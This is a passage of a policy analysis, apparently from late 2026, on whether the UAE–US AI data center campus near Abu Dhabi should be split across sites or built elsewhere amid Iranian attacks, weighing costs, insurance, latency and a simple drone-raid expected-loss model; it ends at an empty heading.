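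The completed buildings are weak evidence of whether the rest of the campus will become a network. Both were already partly built in a November 2025 image, which was still Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image when it updated its page on the project in November 2026. Khazna would have had good reason to finish them under the old plan or the new one.

Khazna's other news, reported by Telecompaper, was that "mobilization for the next phase" was getting under way, which normally means that contractors are bringing in workers and machinery. If the next phase is the rest of Stargate UAE on the same site, the mobilization fits what the two sources told Reuters about the first gigawatt.

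It also matters for the schedule. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt to need eight more buildings of 100 MW each. In its optimistic case, work on all eight would have started in December 2025 and taken a year and a half, finishing in the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI thought it more realistic that the builders would start a few at a time, so its median estimate was January 2028.

The assumed construction time of a year and a half is consistent with the first two buildings. Workers began clearing land for them in June 2025, and Khazna announced their completion 18 months later. The assumed starting date looks more doubtful. If contractors are only now mobilizing for the other eight buildings, the same pace would finish them in mid-2028 at the earliest, and later if the starts are staggered. Epoch AI's median estimate would then be at least five months too early, though G42 could still meet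 the three-year target it set in October 2025.

This calculation assumes that work on the eight buildings did not start during 2026. Epoch AI's image is too old to show whether it did, or whether anyone has begun to install air defenses or reinforce the walls.

The stronger test of the Reuters report will be where Khazna, or another company, builds the second gigawatt. A new site of several hundred megawatts needs a large grid connection and extensive cleared land, so commercial satellite images should show signs of it long before it opens. Even an underground site has to release heat outdoors and needs somewhere to put the excavated rock.

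### Ajman

Khazna is also finishing a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai. Nagraj reported in December that the company was "set to deliver" it. It could be seen as the second location in the new network, alongside the buildings near Abu Dhabi.

Khazna, however, had already broken ground when it announced the project in mid-October 2024, according to EtihadWE's *Khazna announces the UAE’s first AI-optimised data center* (2024). That was seven months before the two presidents unveiled the campus and sixteen months before the war. The design had 20 halls of 5 MW each, and Khazna expected to open the facility by the third quarter of 2025.

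The project then fell more than a year behind, but the war did not cause most of that delay. On 24 February 2026, four days before the first American and Israeli attacks on Iran, BriefGlance's *Khazna's 100MW Liquid-Cooled AI Data Hub Sets New Standard in the UAE* (2026) already gave December 2026 as the date for an initial phase. Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* puts that phase at only 30 MW. Epoch AI expected the Ajman building to be ready in December and did not mention a smaller first stage, so it is unclear whether Ajman will start with 30 MW or all 100.

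The UAE could still count Ajman as part of a network later, since a government that wants its computing spread out would naturally start with the data centers it already has. In October 2024, Khazna had 24 working data centers in the UAE, with a combined 360 MW, and eight more under construction, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* (2024). Data centers in several emirates are therefore not evidence of a new policy.

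The existing sites are also far too small to replace the campus. The 24 data centers averaged 15 MW each, and Khazna expected to reach a total of 850 MW by 2029. The 4 GW that may leave the Abu Dhabi site is nearly five times that total. Rehousing it would require new sites, most of them probably larger than any Khazna ran before the war.

### Al Ain

The project that most resembles the Reuters description belongs to a different company, the Emirati firm Centix Global AI. In early December, it disclosed plans for a 200 MW AI campus at the international airport of Al Ain, an inland city in the emirate of Abu Dhabi. The halls would be underground and hardened, with two independent grid connections and backup power, according to Al Bayan's *«سينتكس» تخطط لمجمع ذكاء اصطناعي بسعة 200 ميجاواط في العين* (2026).

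Centix counts its 200 MW at the grid connection, and about 160 to 170 MW of that would reach the computers. It has divided the total into three parts:

- 50 MW is for Project Falcon, the first phase, which Centix would develop with an investor it has not named.
- 50 MW is for Centix's own AI services, which it would sell to government bodies, companies and local AI laboratories.
- About 100 MW is for large tenants, and Centix is talking to hyperscalers, government bodies and investors about it.

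The plan also shows how denser hardware has made building underground more practical for AI. Centix expects to fit 160 MW of computers into about 270 racks, or nearly 600 kilowatts per rack. Hardware from 2022 would have needed about 4,000 racks. The total heat output is the same, but the denser racks need much less floor space, so builders have less to excavate.

On present evidence, the Al Ain site is a separate commercial project with the same kind of protection that officials are considering for the UAE–US AI Campus. Al Bayan mentions no link between Centix and either G42 or the campus, and does not say when Centix conceived the project. The unnamed investor could be a company close to the state. The site and the campus would serve the same kinds of customers, but those customers are an obvious market for any large data center in the country. If the UAE did include the site in the network,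 it would supply about a twentieth of the missing 4 GW.

Project Falcon is also at a much earlier stage than Ajman. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reported that Centix had signed a framework agreement for the project, a step short of a final contract. Within the next 12 months, Centix hopes to start work on the substation with the Abu Dhabi utility TAQA, complete the detailed design, obtain building permits, sign its first binding customer, close the financing and begin construction. It aims to get its first electricity in mid-2027 and start operating in 2028, but may revise both dates.

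Centix wants to build underground. Paul Griffiths, the chief executive of Dubai Airports, told the Financial Times that the city's new main airport may also have underground facilities, as Warner reported. Griffiths spoke on the record, unlike Reuters' sources. His remark makes the sources' account of underground data centers easier to believe, though it doesn't confirm anything about the campus.

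## The case for continuing to build in the Gulf

Supporters of building AI data centers in the Gulf argue that the region still has the advantages that made it attractive before the war, and that its governments can protect the sites well enough. They do not claim that the attacks are over. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has made this argument most fully. Emirati officials and the leaders of G42 make much the same case, though they have an obvious stake in it.

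Soliman argued in May 2026 that Iran had failed to frighten investors away, because the Gulf still had its capital, energy and geography. The ceasefire later collapsed, and Iranian missiles hit Bahrain again.

### State money

Soliman estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $30 billion to $50 billion. Most of the Gulf's money for it comes from the state, largely through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings and can wait decades for a return. A state that considers AI central to its future can absorb the loss of a building and rebuild, while a listed company has to explain the loss to its shareholders the next quarter. In many of the Gulf agreements, the state also puts up the capital, so the American partners have less of their own money at risk.

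The Gulf's state funds can afford the campus. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, puts the combined assets of the main Qatari, Saudi and Emirati funds at close to $6 trillion. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, all 5 GW would take about 3% of that. The largest American technology companies also pay for computing on this scale, so Soliman exaggerates when he writes that no other class of investor does. But few of those companies would want to do so alone within range of Iranian missiles, so state money makes a real difference in the Gulf.

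But a patient investor can build anywhere. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) noted that G42 had built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, and had plans for data centers in France, Italy and Kazakhstan. State capital explains how the UAE can afford to keep building at home, but the reasons to build there have to come from energy and geography.

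### Cheap energy

Soliman says that AI is "an electricity question" at its most basic level and that the Gulf has the cheapest and most abundant energy on the planet. Sultan Al Jaber, an Emirati minister who also runs the national oil company, likewise called the AI race "an electron race", The Circuit (2026) reported. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, expects the cost of intelligence to eventually equal the cost of energy, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعمل على تطوير شبكات للذكاء الاصطناعي تمتد إلى الهند* (2026).

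Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center today. A gigawatt of computers running all year uses nearly 9 billion kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $525 million. The servers and networks cost $26 billion in Epoch AI's model, or about $5 billion a year if they last five years, which is about ten times the cost of the electricity. Free electricity would therefore cut the total bill by less than a tenth.

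War insurance could cancel much of the saving. Just Security's analysts assume an annual premium of 0.5% of the capital cost, which they consider fairly conservative. On a $38 billion data center, that is $190 million a year, or about 2 cents for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. Gulf electricity would have to be at least that much cheaper than American electricity to offset the premium.

The energy argument is stronger when it is based on how soon a developer can get power, because chips earn nothing while they wait for a grid connection. The UAE's lead in speed was small even before the war. Just Security's analysts calculate that connecting a 100 MW data center took about 22 months on average there, compared with two years in the United States. They then add the insurance premium, a six-month delay and a 10% increase in construction costs, excluding computing equipment. Under those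 assumptions, a data center in the UAE probably earns a lower return than one in the United States.

Soliman acknowledges that Iranian strikes on Gulf power plants would bring "a different order of risk". His energy argument assumes that electricity there will remain reliable as well as cheap.

### Closeness to users

Soliman argues that latency, or delay, will matter more as the industry moves from training models to running them for billions of people. Mumbai is about 2,000 kilometers from the Gulf and about 13,000 from Virginia. By his figures, a signal's round trip to users in South Asia takes 25–40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150–200 milliseconds from the US East Coast. He expects similar advantages in East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

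These figures are plausible. At the speed of light in optical fiber, a round trip to Mumbai takes at least about 20 milliseconds from the Gulf and 130 from Virginia, and actual times are longer because cables don't follow the shortest path.

In December, Xiao told the GITEX technology fair that data centers in the UAE could reach nearly half of Africa in under 100 milliseconds, more than half of Europe in under 60 and Singapore in under 50. Singapore is about 5,900 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a round trip through fiber takes at least 59 milliseconds. His Singapore figure is possible only for a signal traveling one way, so it isn't directly comparable with Soliman's.

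By Soliman's numbers, a user in Mumbai saves 110 to 175 milliseconds per exchange when served from the Gulf rather than Virginia. That is negligible next to the time a model takes to write a long answer, but it matters more in a spoken conversation or when an AI agent sends many requests in a row to software near the user. A hundred such requests would take 11 to 17.5 seconds less.

The comparison with Virginia is the weaker part of the argument, because a data center in Mumbai would serve Mumbai faster than one in Abu Dhabi would. Soliman also writes that Frankfurt cannot serve the eastern Mediterranean quickly enough, but Frankfurt is about 1,800 kilometers from Athens, while Abu Dhabi is about 3,300. The Gulf's location is most useful for serving nearby countries that have few large data centers of their own, including much of East Africa.

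People within reach of the campus will not necessarily become customers, either. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, has said that the campus can serve roughly half the world's population, and Xiao has spoken of about four billion people. EconoTimes pointed out that Xiao gave no method for his figure, and that G42's announcement of the campus named no overseas customers and forecast no export revenue.

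Xiao's stronger argument is that computing capacity is scarce. He said at GITEX that even if companies stopped training new models, the world would have too little capacity to run the existing ones. If he is right, customers will rent chips in Abu Dhabi, whatever the latency, because they cannot get enough elsewhere. But the campus would also lose much of its appeal if the shortage ended.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Ukraine

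Soliman goes further than saying that the Gulf will carry on. He thinks threats tend to make a committed state invest more in the threatened industry, and he gives these examples:

- Taiwan has lived with the threat of a Chinese invasion for five decades. Investors did not flee, and the island built the world's most strategically important cluster of chip factories.
- South Korea learned in 1969 that President Richard Nixon intended to withdraw some of the American troops protecting it. Its president, Park Chung-hee, tightened his authoritarian rule and began a state-led industrial drive, partly to make the country's own weapons.
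- Ukraine expanded its defense technology industry under Russian bombardment, and Western defense companies increased their presence there because of the war.

The South Korean and Ukrainian cases are poor comparisons for the campus because those countries were trying to arm themselves. A government under attack needs more weapons and buys them. Foreign customers, such as a bank in Nairobi, have no new reason to rent computers in Abu Dhabi because Iran attacked it.

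At a Middle East Institute event in June, Soliman drew a closer parallel with Ukraine, saying it had doubled its data center capacity under attack. Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reported the remark without supporting figures. Even if the claim is true, a country that builds at home may still decide that its most important data is safer abroad. In 2022, Ukraine moved a great deal of government data to foreign cloud servers to keep it out of Russia's reach.

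Taiwan is the best of the comparisons, since its chip industry sells mostly to foreigners. But China has threatened Taiwan's factories without ever bombing them, whereas Iran has repeatedly hit data centers in the Gulf. Taiwan's customers also had few alternatives, because hardly anyone else could make the most advanced chips, while OpenAI can run the same Nvidia chips in Texas as in Abu Dhabi.

The industries also differ in who owns them and who works in them. The campus has a local owner, G42, which is paying for the first gigawatt, so Soliman's examples are a fair guide to how the Emirati state will behave, but a poor one to how the campus's American suppliers and tenants will. Taiwan and South Korea could also rely on engineers who had grown up there. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than 90% in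 Israel. In DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026), Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, described the region's AI industry as dependent on foreign models and expatriate expertise.

The UAE's shortage of local specialists hinders developing AI more than hosting it, because a finished data center needs relatively few people. The dependence on foreign tenants is harder to overcome. Soliman told the June event that American technology companies "aren't going to walk away" and that any business in the Gulf "has priced that risk in", though two weeks earlier he had written that some were waiting to see what happened. Khazna said in September that it had seen no slowdown in customer demand, according to The Washington Post. Ma, who otherwise defends the Gulf's prospects, warned in the same article that the projects could become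 "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies.

Soliman's examples are also all successes. Beirut was the Middle East's banking center until civil war broke out in 1975, and much of the business then moved to Bahrain. Beirut is a closer comparison to the campus than an arms industry is, because both Beirut and the campus are hubs that sell services to foreigners.

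### "Doubling down"

Al Otaiba made the Emirati political argument in Washington on 8 May. "We are not hedging," he said, according to the UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026). The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) ends the line with "we're doubling down on it".

By "it," Al Otaiba meant American technology, though people often quote this as a promise to keep building despite the war. He meant that the UAE had chosen the United States as its technology partner and would not look for another. He compared the choice to the country's decision to leave OPEC, the oil exporters' group, after nearly 60 years. He said OPEC was for states that depend on oil, and the UAE now wanted to belong to a "new club" built on AI and trusted partnerships.

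Washington might have more reason to defend Abu Dhabi if American companies have billions of dollars of equipment there. This gives the UAE a reason to build at home besides latency and the price of power. Just Security's analysts mention speculation before the war that the Gulf states were investing with this in mind. Some Americans see a benefit too. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, told the June event that the war had "fortified the case for these partnerships", and described the UAE as a test of whether the United States could export chips securely in very large numbers. But American equipment also attracts Iranian missiles. Iran targeted Amazon's data centers at least partly because they were American.

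Sebastian Sons, a researcher at the German think tank CARPO, told DW that the UAE had invested so much in AI that "turning around won't be an option". This prediction is reasonable, since governments rarely abandon projects they have tied their prestige to. But the UAE cannot recover the money it has already spent by spending more, so only future costs and benefits should determine whether it continues.

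Past spending matters where it makes the next step cheaper. Khazna has finished two buildings near Abu Dhabi, and filling them with computers costs less than starting again in another country. That is a good argument for completing the first 200 MW, but it has almost no bearing on the 4 GW that may go to other sites, where the UAE has announced no construction. Sons expected serious damage only if the conflict lasted a long time and the UAE could not adapt. The war was still going on more than five months later.

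### Building differently

Few people on this side of the debate defend the original design. In his May speech, Al Otaiba said the UAE was reviewing its data centers, energy facilities and logistics hubs and would "harden what needs hardening". He said this on the record, four months before Reuters published its sources' account of the new plan. His statement makes it more certain that there was a review, but he did not mention splitting the campus.

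Soliman had also called for several changes Reuters later described. He wanted governments to avoid putting gigawatts of capacity in "a single target-rich cluster", to install backup power and cooling, and to defend data centers with the same priority as energy facilities. He took the high interception rates in the war's first months as evidence that such a defense was feasible.

Daniel Benaim, the former American official who spoke to Reuters, called changes to harden critical infrastructure "vitally necessary", according to The Straits Times. He expects every country in the region to look for ways to reduce the risk and reassure foreign partners. His argument is narrower than Soliman's, because someone who opposed any new data centers in the Gulf could still want to harden the existing ones.

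Ma sees the March attacks as a test that the region passed, because they affected only three of the Gulf's 233 data centers and "the system absorbed the strike". Counting buildings understates the damage, because the hits on those three disrupted Amazon's cloud in two countries for months and some customers lost data permanently. The count still suggests that many scattered sites are harder to knock out than a few large ones, which supports the new plan better than the old one.

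Soliman sets one limit that enthusiasts tend to leave out: infrastructure that makes no financial sense "will not get built, regardless of strategic intent". His case therefore depends on several factual claims:

- Air defenses and stronger buildings can keep the computers running through repeated attacks, at a price that still leaves a profit.
- Separate sites do not all depend on the same power lines, cables or water, and can still do the work that customers want.
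- The UAE can supply enough electricity and cooling during a war.
- American companies will sign long contracts for the space.
- The United States will keep allowing the chips to leave.

Emirati money can make up for a failure on only some of these points. The UAE can pay for extra concrete, spare generators and even half-empty buildings, but it cannot make Nvidia's chips or force an American company to rent them in Abu Dhabi.

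## The case for waiting or building elsewhere

The Emirati state can decide to build during a war, but the campus also needs private developers, lenders and cloud companies, which can wait for the fighting to stop or put their computers in another country. Most people who recommend either course accept that the Gulf will have some AI data centers but object to building very large ones there now.

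### Reasons to wait

Gary Wojtaszek runs Pure Data Centres, a British company that builds data centers in Europe and the Middle East. In the spring he said the company had temporarily paused its investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* reported that the pause covered an expansion in Abu Dhabi.

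Data center developers usually borrow much of a building's cost against the rent tenants have agreed to pay. Lenders want to know what the building will cost, when it will open and how reliably it will run, and during a war nobody can tell them. In Analysys Mason's *CFO interview* (2026), Mike Schwartz, Pure's finance chief, discussed how a developer can expand while risking as little capital as possible. By that standard, a half-finished building in Abu Dhabi is a poor investment because it puts the developer's capital at risk.

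In CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Joseph Farsakh, a Middle East specialist, asked by "what fiduciary logic" a company's board could approve ten-year commitments under the threat of missiles and drones. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion data center against a $5,000 drone, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). His question is fair, though he has an interest in the answer because Constellation sells electricity to American data centers.

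Some insurers will sell war insurance in the Gulf, but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites an estimate that it became nineteen times as expensive after the fighting began, at $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that is a yearly price, fully insuring a $38 billion data center would cost $1.9 billion a year, more than three times its electricity bill at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Insurers also reduced the amount they would cover, so a developer might not be able to buy that much insurance.

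A developer who starts now may also be copying a design that engineers are about to replace. Ginger Matchett, a strategist at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told Liu and Eadicicco that the war had left data center investment "up in the air" because companies had mostly protected their sites against cyberattacks and given little thought to drones and missiles.

The short life of AI chips strengthens the case. Owners replace them every three to six years, so chips with a five-year life lose a tenth of their value during six months offline. For a gigawatt of computers costing $26 billion, that is $2.6 billion. An ordinary warehouse closed for six months would lose that period's rent but keep about the same value. An outage that long is realistic, since Amazon's service in the UAE was still incomplete six and a half months after the first strike. A developer who waits can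 buy newer chips that do more computing with the same power supply.

Winston Ma, the New York University professor who fears "high-tech real estate with empty servers", worries more about a lack of tenants than about missiles. He told The Washington Post that he expects the big American cloud companies to "hedge their global map", which means spreading their computing so that they depend less on any one region. A Gulf fund can put up a building and supply the power, but the building earns nothing until a cloud company signs a contract to use it. Ma adds a second condition, clear alignment with American regulations. By this reasoning, it makes sense to secure the contracts before building.

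The Emirati government partly agrees with the case for waiting. According to Just Security, its AI minister has described the country's program as a measured expansion and rejected building "blindly" ahead of demand.

### What a year's delay costs

Waiting isn't cheap, though its supporters tend to assume it is. The best evidence comes from a financial model built by Phillips-Robins and his Carnegie colleagues, who are themselves wary of the Gulf. It compares a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries, counting construction, computers, electricity, taxes and revenue over twelve years. Just Security's comparison of Emirati and American returns uses the same model, so it isn't independent evidence.

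In the model, the data center takes in nearly $200 million a month once it is running at full capacity. A year's delay costs an American owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the project's total value. That is more than the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled. At the same rate, delaying the 4 GW that may leave the Abu Dhabi site would cost about $22 billion a year.

By a rough calculation, waiting a year makes financial sense only if the chance of losing the whole data center to an attack in that year is above about one in seven. That is the $550 million lost by waiting divided by the cost of a 100 MW data center, about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's prices. The calculation assumes that waiting a year spares the owner one year of exposure to attack. The March attacks affected three of the Gulf's 233 data centers, so the average one faces much less risk than one in seven. The campus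 faces more risk than average because Iran has threatened it by name. The calculation also leaves out deaths, and outages from attacks that don't destroy the data center.

The lead time weakens the case for waiting longer. By the model's prewar estimate, a data center approved in the UAE today would open in about 22 months, toward the end of 2028. The developer has to guess how dangerous the Gulf will be then, and the strikes of 2026 are only a partial guide to that.

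A developer can also make the decision in stages. The chips are the most expensive part, and suppliers usually deliver them at the end of construction. Land, buildings and utility works make up only about a third of the cost in Epoch AI's model, so a developer could pay for those first and decide on the computers when the building is ready. This is better than stopping altogether, at least for an owner as rich as the Emirati state. But if the war continues and no tenant comes, the result is the empty real estate Ma describes.

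Delay also costs some companies more than others. A cloud company that holds off in Abu Dhabi can send its chips to Texas and earn money there, so it loses little, while a developer whose only land and power are in the UAE bears the full cost. This may explain much of the difference in tone between Emirati companies and American ones, which have said little since the war began.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimated how the war affects returns in the UAE. Without the war's effects, the UAE ranked first of the ten countries, 3.5% ahead of the United States. With a six-month construction delay and moderate extra costs, it was 1.7% behind the United States. With a year's delay, a 20% rise in construction costs and insurance at 1% of the capital cost, it was 7.8% behind and ranked sixth.

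The war has lasted more than nine months, apart from a ceasefire that collapsed, which suggests the worse scenario is more likely. However, Khazna finished the first two buildings on the campus close to schedule, which favors the better scenario. Insurance is the largest uncertainty. If developers had to pay anything like 5%, both scenarios would be too optimistic.

Ma is right to put the contracts first. The Carnegie paper describes demand as the most important driver of returns, and in its model, 5% more revenue raises the value of a data center by about 8.5%. If a fall in revenue works the same way, a 5% discount for tenants worried about missiles would cost the owner more than twice the UAE's prewar lead over the United States.

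Waiting is therefore a good choice for a company that can use its money and chips elsewhere in the meantime and has reason to think the danger will be clearer in a year or so. The second condition is hard to meet while talks between Washington and Tehran are stalled, and a company that waits indefinitely for peace has in practice decided against the Gulf.

### Safer countries

A week before the two presidents unveiled the campus, Carnegie's Sam Winter-Levy objected to putting America's largest AI data centers in the Gulf. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) argued that the United States had spent half a century trying to escape its dependence on the region's oil and should not start depending on it for computing. Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis also warned in The Washington Post before the war about the threat from drones, as Marks recalls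 in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*.

The United States has spent heavily to bring chip manufacturing home because so much of it is in Taiwan, within reach of China. After the strikes, the Carnegie authors added that it would make little sense to move the next critical technology into another danger zone. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council said that companies would have to harden future data centers, perhaps put them underground, or build some outside the country, according to The Next Web.

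In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) describes his opponents as wanting to move AI work from the Gulf to safer places. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy take a more moderate position and would let American companies build some data centers with partners such as G42, but not their largest and most advanced ones.

A 5 GW campus fails that test. Splitting it up would help only a little, because every part of the UAE is within range of Iranian missiles and drones. Several smaller sites would make it less likely that one attack destroyed everything, but American companies would still have just as much computing power in the country.

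In 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy named Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway as alternatives. The 2026 paper widens the list to a loose coalition of democracies that includes India. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has renewable energy and a cool climate that lowers cooling costs, and Australia has sunshine.

The two authors also think the United States could build much more at home, since its energy shortage is largely due to slow permits. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* supports them on cost, finding that a 100 MW data center costs about the same in total in the UAE and the United States. It also found that energy is cheaper in the United States, which contradicts Soliman's claim that Gulf energy is the cheapest anywhere. GovAI calls its estimates provisional, and they leave out the wait for a grid connection at large sites.

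### What the other countries lack

That wait is the main weakness of the alternatives. According to Carnegie, data centers take an average of 34 months from approval to first operation in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States. The American company Colt opened a 100 MW data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land. New data centers in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin wait seven to ten years on average for a grid connection, according to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy*. The Carnegie figures are lower partly because they include sites that generate their own power.

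Finland builds faster than most of Europe but is short of transmission lines. Australia had no known large AI cluster in operation, according to Carnegie. OpenAI paused its Stargate project in Britain because industrial electricity there cost more than four times as much as in the United States, The Next Web reported.

Local opposition to data centers is also growing. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Thai authorities suspended construction of 49 data centers on 4 September 2026 while they drafted rules on safety and resource use. An Emirati developer does not have to worry about this, because the government can order its own utilities to put AI first.

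Delays elsewhere are still easier to fix than the UAE's proximity to Iran, because governments can speed up permits. In the Carnegie model, India would rise from fifth place to second if it built a year faster.

No country is completely safe. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reports that Winter-Levy has warned that attacks on data centers will spread beyond the Middle East. Experts told Axios that American sites were also vulnerable to physical attack and hacking. Finland and Norway, two of the four countries on the 2025 list, border Russia, but both belong to NATO, so an open attack on either would risk war with the whole alliance. Sabotage is more likely there and would probably do less damage than a salvo of cruise missiles.

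Some computing has to stay in the Gulf because governments there require public bodies to keep sensitive data inside the country. When Amazon advised its customers in March to move their computing out of the region, those governments found that the law did not let them, according to Responsible Statecraft. This is a good reason to build some data centers in the UAE, or to change the law, but it does not justify 5 GW, most of which the U.S. and UAE governments reserved for American cloud companies.

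The argument for building elsewhere is addressed mainly to Washington and those companies, whose interests differ from the UAE's. A government with data centers on its soil can tax them, regulate them and insist on local partners. The Carnegie paper compares the power of a large host country to that of an oil exporter, because the host could threaten to take the computers offline. The UAE hopes to gain influence this way, which is one reason American analysts would rather the data centers were built elsewhere. Emirati money in a French or Texan data center earns a return but brings much less influence.

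### American ties as a reason to attack

Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* reports that the IRGC's March threats against American technology companies also covered any facilities they own or use in the Gulf. G42, an Emirati company, owns the campus's first gigawatt, but OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, so Emirati ownership does not protect the campus.

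Responsible Statecraft argues that the Gulf states exposed themselves to this danger by choosing American technology companies over Chinese ones. The American military was running more of its work on the American companies' commercial clouds, and Iran then treated those clouds as part of the enemy's forces. As evidence, it points out that G42 was one of only two non-American companies on the IRGC's list of 29 technology targets, and that Iran did not strike Chinese data centers in the Gulf.

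If this is right, the risk grows as the campus succeeds, because each American tenant gives Iran another reason to attack and each new hall of chips increases what the United States would lose in a strike. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Kahn to expect more attacks on data centers if they become hubs for military information.

One part of the argument goes beyond the evidence. Responsible Statecraft and CSIS both say, in almost the same words, that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targets for the American military, but neither shows that this work ran in the buildings Iran hit.

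Farsakh reports that advisers in Gulf governments now ask whether siding with Washington made them safer or "painted a target" on them. He notes that Iran hit the UAE, which has close ties to both Israel and the United States, harder than it hit Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. But Iranian strikes also hurt the more cautious states, stopping gas production at Ras Laffan in Qatar. Goldman Sachs projected that a long conflict could shrink the economies of Qatar and Kuwait by up to 14%, compared with about 5% for the UAE.

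The strongest reply is that the UAE could not have built a neutral campus of this size. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in 2025 that China could not make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone export them in large numbers. Without the American tie, the UAE would have had a much smaller project, which Iran might have ignored as not worth attacking.

Before the war, Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" for the Gulf because it might bring American protection, Semafor reported. The American presence did not stop Iran from hitting Amazon's facilities. It may have helped keep missiles away from the campus, but for most of 2026 the campus was a building site with little to destroy. There will be more to destroy once OpenAI's computers are running there.

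## Does splitting the campus make it harder to disable?

The network that Reuters' sources described spreads computing capacity over several distant sites instead of one. This does not stop drones from getting through, but it can limit how much computing stops when one does, as long as the sites do not share a point of failure such as a grid connection.

### An illustration with 20 drones

Suppose an attacker sends 20 drones at a campus, and each has a 5% chance of getting past the defenses and hitting it. These numbers are invented, but 5% is close to Soliman's figure for the share of Iranian drones that had gotten through by early May.

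The chance that all 20 drones fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one hits is 64%. If any hit stops the whole campus, the expected loss (the average over many such raids) is 64% of capacity.

Suppose the same capacity is split equally across ten sites, and the attacker sends two drones to each. A site stops if either drone hits it, which has a 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10%, chance of happening. The expected loss of capacity is also about 10%.

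Splitting the campus means that a hit stops a tenth of the capacity instead of all of it. On average, one of the 20 drones still gets through, and the chance of at least one hit is still 64%.

Splitting the campus helps by removing shared failure points, and distance is one way to do that. Ten buildings on one campus would also lose about 10% of their capacity if one were disabled, provided each had its own power, cooling and network connections.

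Distance reduces some shared risks that a designer may overlook, such as a fire spreading to the building next door or emergency crews closing a whole site. But ten distant sites that all depend on one power line are no harder to disable than the original campus if the attacker finds the line.

Dispersal also thins the defenses, because the same interceptors and crews have to cover more places. If that raises each drone's chance of success from 5% to 15%, the expected loss across ten sites rises to about 28%.

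| Arrangement | Each drone's chance of hitting | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One campus that any hit stops | 5% | 64% |
| One campus of ten buildings that share nothing, two drones to each | 5% | 10% |
| Ten sites that share nothing, two drones to each | 5% | 10% |
| The same ten sites with thinner defenses | 15% | 28% |
| Ten sites that share nothing, all 20 drones to one site | 5% | 6% |
| The same raid with thinner defenses | 15% | 10% |
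| Ten sites with one shared failure point, all 20 drones to that point | 5% | 64% |

Whether dispersal is worthwhile depends heavily on how the single campus would be designed. The ten sites do better than a campus that one hit would shut down, unless each drone's chance of hitting them exceeds 40%. But they do worse than a campus of ten independent buildings if their defenses are even slightly weaker than the campus's.

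Splitting the campus into more sites also reduces the expected loss. If each drone has a 5% chance of disabling the site it targets and the raid is spread as widely as possible, five 1 GW sites would lose about 19% of their capacity on average, while fifty 100 MW sites would lose about 2%.

### If the attacker concentrates on a few sites

In a single raid on equal sites, concentrating the drones reduces the expected loss of capacity, because hitting a site that has already stopped has no further effect. Sending all 20 drones to one site gives a 64% chance of stopping it, but that site holds only a tenth of the capacity.

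An attacker might still concentrate its drones on one site if that site were worth more than the others. The obvious candidate is the first gigawatt near Al Dhafra Air Base, a fifth of the planned capacity. If any hit shut down the whole gigawatt, 20 drones sent there would cause an expected loss of 13% of the planned capacity, more than the same drones would cause across ten equal sites.

Concentration is also more dangerous when the attacker can come back. If each drone has a 15% chance of stopping a site, a raid of 20 has a 96% chance of stopping it. Ten such raids, one on each site, would take 200 drones and would probably stop nine or ten of the sites if nobody repaired any in the meantime. By Soliman's count, Iran had launched more than 5,000 drones by early May. In a long campaign, then, dispersal mainly gives the defender time, which is useful only if crews can repair sites faster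 than the enemy damages them.

The illustration also treats each drone's chance of a hit as independent, but drones that arrive together can overwhelm a lightly defended site, so the true figure for a concentrated raid could be well above 15%. It assumes that any hit stops everything at its target, which overstates the damage to a large site with good internal separation. It also counts a week's outage the same as a building that burns down.

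Expected loss also doesn't account for how many sites a user needs. If each drone has a 5% chance of scoring a hit, a service that can run on any eight of the ten sites survives 93% of raids spread evenly across them. At 15%, it survives only 44%. A job that needs all ten sites at once stops in 64% of raids even at 5%, the same share as on a single campus that any hit would shut down.

### What the theory of defense adds

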